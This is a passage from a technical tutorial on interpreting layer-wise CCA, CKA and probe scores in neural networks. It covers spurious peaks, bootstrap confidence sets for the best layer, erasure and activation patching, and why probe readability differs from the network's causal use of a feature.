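Suppose one unit equals the feature at first, and each block adds unrelated noise whose standard deviation is a fifth of the feature's. The unit's correlation with the feature is 1/√(1 + 0.04) = 0.98 after one block and 1/√(1 + 10 × 0.04) = 0.85 after ten. The correlation peaks at the first layer, but it is nearly as high at the next few.

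*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) shows how strong this effect can be. With CKA, the team found that the layers of vision transformers resemble one another across most of the network, whereas those of ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, fall into distinct stages. Both kinds of network have residual connections, but the copied part was much larger relative to the computed part in the transformers. When the team trained transformers without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to those after it.

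Layer-wise scores in language models also have broad plateaus. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used probes to score the layers of several models and found smooth curves over much of their depth. The three best layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, and in one model by only 0.0005. *BLADE* (2026), a method for deciding when a language model has reasoned enough to stop, selects four layers to read from. Across ten runs, it chose largely different layers but performed almost equally well. The paper suggests that the layers hold redundant information and warns against treating the selected ones as uniquely important.

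A plateau's meaning depends on whether it is high or low. If a feature has a held-out CCA score of 0.9 at every layer, the curve has no peak, but the feature is readable everywhere. MFCC 1 in the oral-cancer study comes close to this. A rule that treats every missing peak as a failure to encode would misclassify such a feature, so the curve's height should be considered before its shape. For a high plateau, the report should give the range of layers rather than the single highest-scoring layer.

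### Peaks from changes in width or resolution

A change in layer dimensions can create a peak without any learning. In the simplest case, a layer has more units than its neighbours, which usually raises its chance level in both CCA and ordinary CKA.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) found that CKA falls when fewer units are sampled. If a researcher records 100 units from every layer, the sample may include all of a narrow layer but only a small fraction of a wide one. The curve could then peak at the narrow layer for this reason alone.

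Pooling can create a peak even when the chance level is flat. Suppose the feature is average loudness over four time steps, and loudness varies independently from step to step. Each layer has one unit, which outputs average loudness over a window that gets longer with depth. If the unit's window contains the feature's four steps or lies within them, the correlation between the two averages is the square root of the ratio of the shorter length to the longer.

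| Layer | Time steps in the window | CCA score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.71 |

The peak at layer 3 shows only that the layer's window is as long as the feature's. A feature averaged over eight steps would peak at layer 4. Image networks that shrink the grid of positions between stages can have the same problem, so those boundaries are worth marking on the plot.

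To check for such a peak, you can average all layers over the same window before scoring them. In this example, averaging layers 1 and 2 over the four steps brings both scores to 1, and the peak becomes a plateau followed by a fall. This may be why MR-HuBERT's coarser time step did not affect the word curve, since the researchers averaged every layer over whole words. You can also compare the curve with that of an untrained copy of the network, which has the same widths and windows.

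*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks that analyse electrical brain activity. In one network, a middle layer scored 0.202 higher than the output layer, the largest such gap in the study. The curve for an untrained copy followed the trained network's curve, so the paper attributes the gap to the architecture.

### How certain is the peak's location?

Some layer always has the highest score, even if the curve is flat. Some layer also always has the steepest drop, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out about their own plots in *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026). They studied why audio-language models forget a background sound, such as rain, from the first turn of a conversation. They used CKA to compare activations from failed and successful trials, and marked the "drop layer", where similarity between corresponding layers fell most steeply.

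They call this layer a visual aid and say it doesn't locate the failure. The curve starts near zero and climbs steeply in the first few layers, and the marker usually lands in that early part. A made-up curve of 0, 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 shows how this can happen. Its steepest drop, just after the second layer, is only 0.05 and could be noise.

The main analysis averaged CKA over layers 6 to 20. Failed trials were more similar to trials from short conversations than to successful trials of the same length, by 0.054 to 0.067. These differences are small, because the chance level of ordinary CKA on at most 80 pairs of trials could differ by as much between the two comparisons. Replacing activations gave stronger evidence. In 16-turn conversations that one model had failed, inserting layer-25 activations from successful trials with the same sound raised accuracy from 13% to 75%, while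 activations from trials with a different sound raised it only to 17%.

For a peak, resampling the examples shows which layers could plausibly be the highest:

1. Fit the CCA weights on the training set and keep them fixed. Pick the layer with the highest validation score as the reference.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement. If several rows come from one speaker or recording, draw whole speakers or recordings.
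3. Score every layer on this same draw. Record the top layer and the reference layer's lead over each of the others.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.
5. Exclude a layer only if the 95% interval for the reference layer's lead over it is entirely above zero. Report all the remaining layers.

The table gives an example with six layers, with layer 4 as the reference. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, and the scores of any two layers correlate at 0.9 across draws because they come from the same examples. The standard error of a lead is then 0.02 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.009.

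| Layer | Score | Share of draws in which it is top | Lead of layer 4, with 95% interval | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.22 (0.20 to 0.24) | No |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1% | 0.020 (0.002 to 0.038) | No |
| 4 | 0.72 | 86% | – | Yes |
| 5 | 0.71 | 13% | 0.010 (−0.008 to 0.028) | Yes |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) | No |

The researcher should report a peak at layers 4 to 5. This result depends on scoring all layers on the same draw. With a separate draw for each layer, the interval for layer 3 would run from −0.035 to 0.075, and the test could not exclude that layer from the peak.

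Layer 3 is borderline. The table contains five comparisons, and using 99% intervals to allow for that would keep layer 3 in the set. The model confidence set, which *VARX-L* (2015) uses to compare forecasting models, is a more systematic method. For layers, it starts with all of them and tests whether they could be equally good. If not, it removes the worst and tests again, until the test finds no difference among the remaining layers. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) develops the theory for such sets, including cases where several candidates tie for best.

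Resampling should be over examples, not layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing the best of 100 trained probes, where resampling the probes gave uselessly narrow intervals because the same probe kept scoring best.

Choosing the reference on validation data also matters, because in the brain-activity study, choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because of this choice.

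CKA needs a different kind of resampling, because drawing with replacement puts copies of the same example in the sample. In a sample of n examples, about n off-diagonal entries in the similarity table then compare an example with itself. This brings back roughly the bias that debiased CKA removes by ignoring the diagonal. Drawing a random half of the examples without replacement avoids the copies, and for a simple average it gives the right standard error for the full sample.

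*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) checked CKA scores at three layers by sampling examples with replacement, 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes. The scores changed little and moved closer to the 5,000-example estimate as the samples grew. But that estimate also came from samples containing duplicates, so the check could not detect a bias shared by all four sample sizes.

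Resampling examples accounts for only one source of uncertainty. He and colleagues resampled their 40 test speakers and used the same draw for both models, but the phone gain was 0.12 points in one training run and 1.55 in another, which shows how much retraining alone can change a result. To claim that an architecture tends to encode a feature at a certain depth, a researcher needs several networks trained from different starting weights.

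The kind of input can also change where the curve rises. In two-turn conversations, Xiao and colleagues' probes identified the background sound with 50% accuracy by layer 5 of one model. With the same network and sounds but 16-turn conversations, accuracy was still around 20% at layer 15, then climbed steeply between layers 16 and 21.

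## Testing whether the layer at the peak is responsible for the feature

After resampling has narrowed a peak to one or two layers, calling those layers responsible for the feature could mean that they compute it, that they hold it in its most readable form, or that later layers use it in the form it has there. A score curve measures only readability. To support either of the other claims, a researcher has to compare neighbouring layers, or alter the activations and see how the output changes.

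### Three claims, three layers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, each either 1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common. The feature is the product ab, which is 1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ. The network's task is to output abc.

Layer 1 outputs a single number, v = ab + c/2, and layer 2 passes it on unchanged. Layer 3 has two units, one for the sign of v, which always equals ab, and one for its size, |v|. The size is 1.5 when abc is 1 and 0.5 when abc is −1, so the network computes its output from the size alone.

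| Stage | Activations | CCA score for ab | Gain in R² | Does reversing ab alone change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a, b, c | 0 | – | Yes |
| Layer 1 | v | 0.89 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Layer 2 | v | 0.89 | 0 | Yes |
| Layer 3 | sign of v, \|v\| | 1 | 0.20 | No |

Layer 1 computes ab, which no weighted sum of the inputs can recover. Layer 3 combines layer 2's copy of ab with c to get the answer. Layer 3 also contains a clean copy of ab, a by-product that affects nothing. The score peaks at layer 3, so a researcher who saw only the curve would pick that layer, even though the last copy the network uses is in layer 2.

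### The gain from one layer to the next

The simplest test for where a network computes a feature is the change in held-out R²,

gain at layer l = R²(l) − R²(l − 1).

A large gain between two layers shows that the operation between them made the feature easier to read. Measuring the same gain in untrained copies of the network shows how much of it comes from the architecture. CCA and ridge regression suit this test better than linear CKA, which can rise even if the feature is no easier to read.

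The gain reflects only the last step of a computation. For example, a network can compute ab by adding a and b, taking the absolute value and subtracting 1. A layer that outputs a + b does part of this computation, but its output has a correlation of 0 with ab, so the next layer, which takes the absolute value, gets a gain of 1. The gain also doesn't measure whether the network uses the feature, as the 0.20 at layer 3 shows.

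### Erasing the feature

Erasure tests use by removing the directions that carry the feature and running the rest of the network on what remains. If h is the layer's activations for one input and μ is their average, the edited activations are

h′ = h − P(h − μ),

where P projects onto the directions to remove. If performance drops, the output depended on something in those directions.

Erasing one feature can also remove part of a correlated feature, which may be the one the network uses. Suppose the singers' pitch and loudness correlate at 0.8, and a layer has one unit for pitch and one for loudness. After a linear eraser removes pitch, whatever remains is uncorrelated with pitch, so its correlation with loudness can be at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A network that used only loudness would get worse, and the researcher might conclude that it used pitch. Regressing loudness out of the pitch values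 before looking for the directions avoids this, because the eraser then removes only the pitch unit.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before erasure was 94% because it could see the words it had to predict.

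| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
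| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

In the row for grammatical relations, the erasure removed too much. Removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the layer whether or not those directions relate to grammar. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

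Erasure can also remove too little. A linear eraser leaves any nonlinear trace of the feature, and later layers may rebuild the feature from it. When the team erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. So an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network does not use the feature, unless probes on the later layers also fail to find it.

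### Swapping activations between inputs

In activation swapping, usually called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a source input, then runs it on a target input and replaces some of the activations at one layer with those from the source run. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activations influence it. In a network without shortcut connections, copying a whole layer always reproduces the source's output, so the researcher must copy only some units, positions or directions for the test to be informative.

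Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared swapping activations with linear probes in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. They took an image with two shapes and made a copy with one removed. In the middle layers, they copied the activations for the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The network's answer changed from one to two, although that shape's patch looked the same in both images, so the patch's activations in those layers evidently contained information about the rest of the image.

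Probes could barely decode the count from the shape patches in those middle layers. They passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where swapping the patches no longer changed the answer. By contrast, probes on the summary token, which the network uses to produce its answer, passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Probing was a harder test than swapping because it required the exact count out of ten. In images with three or four shapes, swaps moved the answer towards the source's count, but often not all the way. The middle layers may therefore hold a rough count that is enough to shift the output but not enough for a probe to decode the exact number. Even so, a score curve for the shape patches would peak in layers where the network no longer uses those patches.

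A swap transfers everything in the copied activations, including features nobody has measured. It helps to pair inputs that differ in the feature and little else, and to replace only the part of the activations that lies along the feature's directions. This can be done by adding P(h_source − h_target) to h_target, where P projects onto those directions.

### Erasure at the peak in EEG models

The clearest application of these ideas to hand-computed features is *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, from May 2026. The researchers took three networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, each with 12 layers, and kept their weights fixed. For each of five tasks, a linear classifier read the answer from the last layer. The tasks were detecting depression, stress and seizures, and classifying sleep stages and types of seizure. The researchers tested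 each of the 63 features in every network and task, in four steps:

1. At every layer, they fitted a ridge regression from the 200 averaged activations to the feature, using the training set.
2. They chose the layer with the highest R² on the validation set as the peak. A feature counted as readable if its R² was at least 0.04 and beat the shuffled and random-number controls by at least 0.01. Two smaller conditions required the peak to beat the next-best layer by 0.002 and prevented one column from supplying nearly all of a feature's score.
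3. At the peak, they computed the covariance between each unit and each column of the feature, and removed the directions that these covariances span. A feature had at most six columns, so this took out no more than six of 200 directions.
4. They ran the remaining layers and measured the drop in the task score on test recordings. A feature counted as used if the 95% interval for the drop lay above zero, the result survived a correction for testing 63 features, and the drop exceeded the one from removing random directions.

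Of the 847 combinations in which the feature was readable, 648 (76.5%) passed the last step. In the other 199, erasing the feature had no confirmed effect. The results varied widely. In one network, erasing any of the 63 features made seizure detection worse, while in another only six features mattered for detecting stress.

The 76.5% figure may overstate how many of these features the networks use. Many of the frequency features correlate with one another above 0.8, so erasing one removes much of the others. The researchers merged such groups when they added up effects by family, but not when they counted features. The random control is also lenient. Directions chosen by covariance tend to have high variance, and removing them does more damage than removing typical random directions, whatever the feature. Directions found from a shuffled feature also tend to have high variance, so they make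 a stricter control. The researchers computed that control but did not require a feature's effect to exceed it.

In one network, erasing any one of several different features lowered the seizure-type score from 0.70 to about 0.17. Such large and similar drops look more like a general breakdown of the classifier than the loss of one feature. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the team resampled individual stretches of recording instead of whole patients.

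The eraser is linear, so the study could also have missed features that the networks use in a nonlinear form. More importantly for finding the layer that encodes a feature, the researchers erased each feature only at its peak, so they could show that the peak layer matters but not that it matters more than its neighbours.

### Peaks are good for choosing a layer

The best evidence for relying on peaks comes from work on reusing part of a network. Pasad and colleagues kept the weights of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fixed and trained new models on one layer at a time to recognise phones, transcribe speech and work out what a speaker wants. For each combination of task and network, they ranked the layers by word-level CCA score and by task performance. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.90 over ten combinations.

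A common alternative is to give the new model a weighted sum of all layers and let it learn the weights. The learned weights correlated with the layers' performance at only 0.66 on average, even though, unlike the CCA scores, they are specific to the task. For the tasks about a speaker's meaning, the best layer was always among the three with the highest word scores. For phone recognition and transcription, the best layer was among the top six for both phones and words. CCA scores don't always predict performance, however. Two late layers of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model had a phone score of 0.6, but models trained on them never learned to transcribe speech.

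Pasad also used the curves to improve fine-tuning. Phone and word scores fall over the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, which suggested that those layers were a poor starting point for transcription. Resetting the top three layers to random weights before fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting only the top layer cut it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

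A CCA score measures how well the feature can be recovered from a layer by something outside the network. A new model trained on that layer also recovers the feature from outside, which is why its results agree so well with the CCA score. For the same reason, the agreement isn't evidence of where the original network computes or uses the feature. A new model that takes its input from layer 6 doesn't use the original layers 7 to 12. In the three-layer example, someone who needed ab for a new task should take it from layer 3, although layer 1 computed it and the network's output doesn't depend on layer 3's copy.

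### Readable information that the network does not use

Networks often carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes on one of these models still identified the tense of new sentences with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was the same for a model trained on mixed tenses.

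Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In models trained on the full data, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered accuracy for tense from 82% to 61%. A feature can therefore be readable because it was in the input and nothing removed it.

Similarly, the phrase boundaries in the BERT table were easy to decode from the last layer, but erasing them there did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six is a small sample.

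Elazar and colleagues then repeated the erasure at each layer, this time hiding the words that BERT had to predict. Erasing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, so BERT does seem to use them, but earlier in the network. Erasing the 12 parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read them accurately only towards the end, so a researcher relying on probes would have missed layer 3.

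Work from 2026 on newer models mostly points the same way:

- Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads from a language model whether a statement is true. They split the activations into 16,384 candidate features. Among the 100 that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Some of that gap is built in, since one list selects for influence on the answer.
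- In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many task variables from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.
- *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probes at every layer of two models that handle text and images. Changing the activations along one direction at a selected layer had a clear effect in one model and none in the other.

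*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, does not treat probing alone as an explanation of a network's mechanism, but it describes probes as useful when combined with interventions.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Changing the network at a layer and getting the expected behaviour may not confirm that the feature is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J predicted correctly. To locate a fact such as the city a landmark is in, the researchers added noise to the landmark's name, restored the original activations at a few layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then tried to replace the fact by editing the weights of a single layer.

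The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success. The strength of the located signal explained 1.6% on its own and added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the signal to explain. But the pattern held for other editing methods and other kinds of edit, where the signal added at most 3.2 percentage points.

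Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They see finding where a network stores a fact as a different question from finding the best place to change it, and they don't conclude that the localisation was wrong.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words, as the likely location of truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads, which suggested that the probes had found the right location. But when they trained the edits to work as well as possible, editing random heads worked just as well. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as retraining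 across the whole model, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

An edit trained on the output can succeed almost anywhere, because later layers respond to whatever they receive. Erasure is less exposed to this problem, since the researcher chooses the directions from the feature without looking at the output. That makes it a better test of a peak, provided the researcher applies it along the whole curve:

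1. Erase the feature at every layer in turn, removing the same number of directions each time.
2. Compare the damage with that from directions found using a shuffled feature, and from random directions with as much variance as the erased ones.
3. Repeat the erasure after regressing correlated features out of Y.
4. Fit new probes to the erased layer and the layers after it, to check that the feature has not come back.
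5. Swap activations along the feature's directions, between inputs that differ in little else.
6. Plot the damage against depth beneath the score curve, with intervals from resampling whole people or recordings.

If the damage is greatest at the peak and clearly smaller at the neighbouring layers, the network probably depends on the feature most at that layer. If the damage disappears before the peak, and step 4 shows no sign of the feature coming back, the network has probably stopped using the feature by the peak, where it is easiest to read.

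## Finding out why a peak is missing

Erasing a feature or swapping activations requires choosing a layer, and a low, flat score curve doesn't show which layer to choose. Such a curve has at least eight possible causes. In the first six rows of the table, the network may still encode the feature. Only the last two rows concern what the network learned or could learn.

| Cause | How it flattens the curve | Sign | Check |
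|---|---|---|---|
| The feature hardly varies across the inputs | Unrelated variation in the units swamps the small differences in the feature | A narrow histogram | Add inputs with extreme values |
| The measurement of the feature is noisy | Errors in Y match nothing in the layer, so every score shrinks | Two estimates from the same input disagree | Correlate the two estimates and work out the highest possible score |
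| Pooling removed the feature | Averaging cancels whatever depends on position or order | The score rises when positions have their own columns | Score activations with less pooling |
| The feature lies in low-variance directions | Linear CKA weights directions by variance | CKA is low but held-out CCA is high | Compute both scores |
| The feature is present but not linearly readable | Its contributions cancel in every weighted sum | Linear scores are at chance but a nonlinear probe succeeds | Train a nonlinear probe on the layer and on the raw input |
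| Strong regularisation or heavy dimension reduction hid the feature | Both suppress small directions | The held-out score rises with a weaker penalty or more components | Repeat the analysis over a range of settings |
| This network did not learn the feature | Its training did not lead it to extract the feature | Another network of the same design has a peak | Score networks with other training |
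| No network of this kind could learn it | The architecture can't compute the feature | Training on the feature itself keeps failing | Look for a proof, or run training tests |

The checks take longer towards the bottom of the table. A histogram takes seconds, while the last row may require training many networks. A missing peak can have more than one cause, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

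### Noise in the feature matrix

A computed feature can contain errors even though its formula always gives the same answer for the same input. Software that estimates pitch sometimes reports a note an octave too high, and a slope fitted to a few points can change a lot if one point moves. The formula and the network may also receive different inputs. If a researcher measures fine texture on full-size photographs but shrinks them for the network, part of the feature describes detail that the network never received.

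You can measure the noise by computing the feature twice from separate parts of the same input, such as the two halves of a held note. If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation r between the two estimates is the share of each estimate's variance that reflects the true value. A layer that encodes the true value exactly then has a CCA score of only √r, and linear CKA for a one-column feature is multiplied by r.

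With r = 0.25, a CCA peak of 0.9 falls to 0.45, and neighbouring layers at 0.6 fall to 0.3. The gap is half as large and may be too small to detect in a small sample. Dividing the scores by √r restores their heights but also doubles their margins of error, so improving the measurement or adding examples is better.

### A feature that no weighted sum can recover

Suppose a layer has two units, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The feature is their product, which is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ.

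| x₁ | x₂ | Feature x₁x₂ | x₁ × feature | x₂ × feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns each add up to zero, so neither unit correlates with the feature, and neither does any weighted sum of them. Linear CCA and linear CKA are therefore both 0, even though the layer determines the feature exactly.

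RBF CKA does better, but not by much. Two examples are a distance of 2 apart if they differ in one sign and 2√2 apart if they differ in both. With a kernel of width σ, their similarities are a = exp(−2/σ²) and a², and the score works out as

RBF CKA = (1 − a) / √(2(1 + a)² + (1 − a)²).

For σ = 2, the median distance, a is 0.61 and the score is 0.17. As σ shrinks, the score rises towards 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. At that limit, each combination resembles only itself and x₁ alone would also score 0.58, so the score isn't evidence about the product in particular.

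The next table compares this layer with three others, assuming a large sample.

| Units in the layer | CCA | Linear CKA | RBF CKA, width at the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| x₁, x₂ and 18 other independent signs | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| x₁x₂ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 20 independent signs, RBF CKA is at most about 0.04 at any width. So when a layer has many active directions, a low RBF score is weak evidence that a nonlinear feature is absent. Once a later layer has a unit for the product, CCA is 1 whatever else the layer contains.

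The CCA score also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 in 80% of the examples instead of half, the first layer's score rises from 0 to 0.73, with no change to the network. Both inputs are then −1 in only 4% of the examples, so the sum x₁ + x₂ is nearly always 2 when the product is 1. The sum is always 0 when the product is −1, so it predicts the product fairly well.

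To look for a nonlinear feature, the researcher can add the squares and pairwise products of the layer's principal components to X, then compute held-out CCA. For 50 components, this adds 1,275 columns to the original 50, so at 50 examples per column the researcher needs about 66,000 examples. This method would find a feature that is the product of two signs but not one that is the product of three. A small neural network probe is more flexible.

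Flexible probes are harder to interpret, though, because a powerful enough probe could compute the feature from the pixels without the network. The researcher should therefore also train the same probe on the raw input. If it does as well on the input as on the layer, the feature is present in the layer, but the network has not made it easier to read.

Lampinen and colleagues describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system calculates with encrypted data and every intermediate result stays encrypted. Such a system could compute and use a feature without a simple probe being able to read it at any step. These calculations are generally too slow for practical use, and they suggest that practical constraints like this may push real networks towards simpler formats.

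### Why simple features take up more variance

The experiments described earlier, with one easy and one hard feature, showed that complex features are more likely than simple ones to be readable but still get a low CKA score.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes the full design, in which a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was a copy of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is equivalent to the product of four signs. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant.

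As given earlier, the easy feature has over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Because one direction has more than half of the variance, the participation ratio (PR) is below 4. Linear CKA equals V × √PR, where V is the feature's share of the variance, so it is at least 0.5 for the easy feature and at most about 0.1 for the hard one, although both are perfectly readable.

The network still used the hard, low-variance feature. The researchers computed the difference between the layer's typical activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. For the hard feature, this reversed the network's answers about that feature on every test input, and only extremely large changes also affected its answers about the easy feature. Reversing the hard feature's answers took a smaller change than reversing the easy feature's, because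 the activations for the hard feature's two values were closer together.

#### Where the difference comes from

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The easy feature had a head start, since a linear probe could already read it with at least 98% accuracy before training. Its variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

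Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a complex feature. Take two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and a feature that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

- One unit detects "x or y", another detects "x and y", and the next layer subtracts the second from the first.
- One unit detects "x but not y", another detects "y but not x", and the next layer adds them.

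Both pairs of units have a CCA score of 1 and a linear CKA of 0.45, but the feature explains only a third of the variance in each pair. The other two thirds varies with x + y in the first pair and with x − y in the second, and these two quantities are uncorrelated. When a unit only copies an input, that input explains all of the unit's variance.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the hard feature's four inputs, instead of by the feature alone. The easy feature still explained much more variance when the network learned both features together, but this gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first. The two explanations together therefore account for most of the original difference.

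#### Edges and higher-order statistics

A basic edge detector computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. The first layer of an image network can do this, and nearly every photograph contains edges. A higher-order statistic, such as whether strong edges at one scale coincide with strong edges at another, depends on products of pixel values, so it needs more computation, and a network can compute it in many different ways. If the results above carry over, edges will account for far more of the variance in a network that computes both features equally well, and a linear CKA curve may have a peak for edges but none for the higher-order statistic.

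That is an extrapolation from small networks, and it has exceptions. The researchers also trained image networks to name the colour, texture and shape of single objects. Colour, the easiest feature, had the most variance in networks without residual connections, but shape had the most in ResNets, even though they had learned colour first. Measuring V for each feature is therefore safer than assuming that the simpler one has more variance.

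Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers keep studying the features that are easiest to detect. They also caution against ignoring variance altogether, because many low-variance directions contain only noise. Their network had two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the preceding layer could affect them. CCA gives the other dimensions the same weight as those two, which is another reason to compute it on held-out examples.

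#### Dimension reduction and regularisation

The same experiments show how dimension reduction can hide a feature. When the researchers kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. As they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later components. The number of components that is enough for one network may therefore be too small for another.

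Regularisation has a more gradual effect, as with ridge regression earlier. Harvey and colleagues also describe a version of CCA that replaces the layer's covariance matrix C with (1 − α)C + αI, where I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary CCA at α = 0 and linear CKA at α = 1. In the earlier example of a layer with variances of 100 and 1, the small direction counts as much as the large one at α = 0, about a ninth as much at α = 0.9, and a hundredth as much at α = 1. If a feature peaks on held-out data at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.9, the penalty explains the missing peak.

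### Face identity in brain scans

Neuroscience has a well-documented case of one method missing a signal that another found. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared brain scans and single-neuron recordings of face patches in macaque monkeys, which are brain areas that respond strongly to faces. According to the science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw photographs of five men from five angles, and four monkeys had electrodes while five had scans, with only one monkey in both groups.

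Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) could decode the angle of the face the monkey was seeing from the scans of every face patch. It could not decode which man's face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried that information very strongly.

An earlier version of the study, with four men and two scanned monkeys, appears in Dubois (2013), *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*. In the frontmost patch, 159 neurons together identified the man almost perfectly, while scans of the same patch gave no significant result. Dubois looked for the reason by testing three possible causes:

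- **Weak signal.** Scans are often noisier towards the front of the temporal lobe. But the signal in the frontmost patch was about as good as in two other patches of one monkey, where the analysis had found the angle.
- **Few active neurons.** If only a few neurons respond to each man, blood flow changes little. But in one patch the code for identity was slightly less sparse than the code for angle, and only the angle was readable.
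- **Scattered neurons.** In that same patch, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same angle. There was no sign that they tended to prefer the same man.

Dubois concluded that scattering was the main reason. Each measurement covered a cubic millimetre, which holds 20,000 neurons or more. Averaging loses nothing if all the neurons prefer the same angle, but if each neuron prefers one of two men at random, the average responses to the two men differ by only about 0.7% (1/√20,000) of a single neuron's difference. Pooling a network's activations can cancel a feature in the same way. *Decoding the Brain*, a critique of pattern analysis, also notes that averaging over a whole brain region obscures the information in its local patterns.

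The explanation is plausible but not certain, because Dubois reached it partly by elimination and most of the neurons came from monkeys that were not scanned. The thesis includes 28 neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, and these also carried some identity information. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports distinguishing two faces using brain scans of people, so the result is not a general limit of brain scanning.

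The failure to find identity is informative because the same scans and the same kind of classifier did find viewing angle, so the experiment was not simply broken. Dubois also tried a second method, which looks for a weaker response when a feature repeats, and found no consistent sign of identity or angle in the two monkeys. Because the angle was known to be there, Dubois concluded that this second experiment was probably too weak, and drew no conclusion from it about identity.

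### One network or every network

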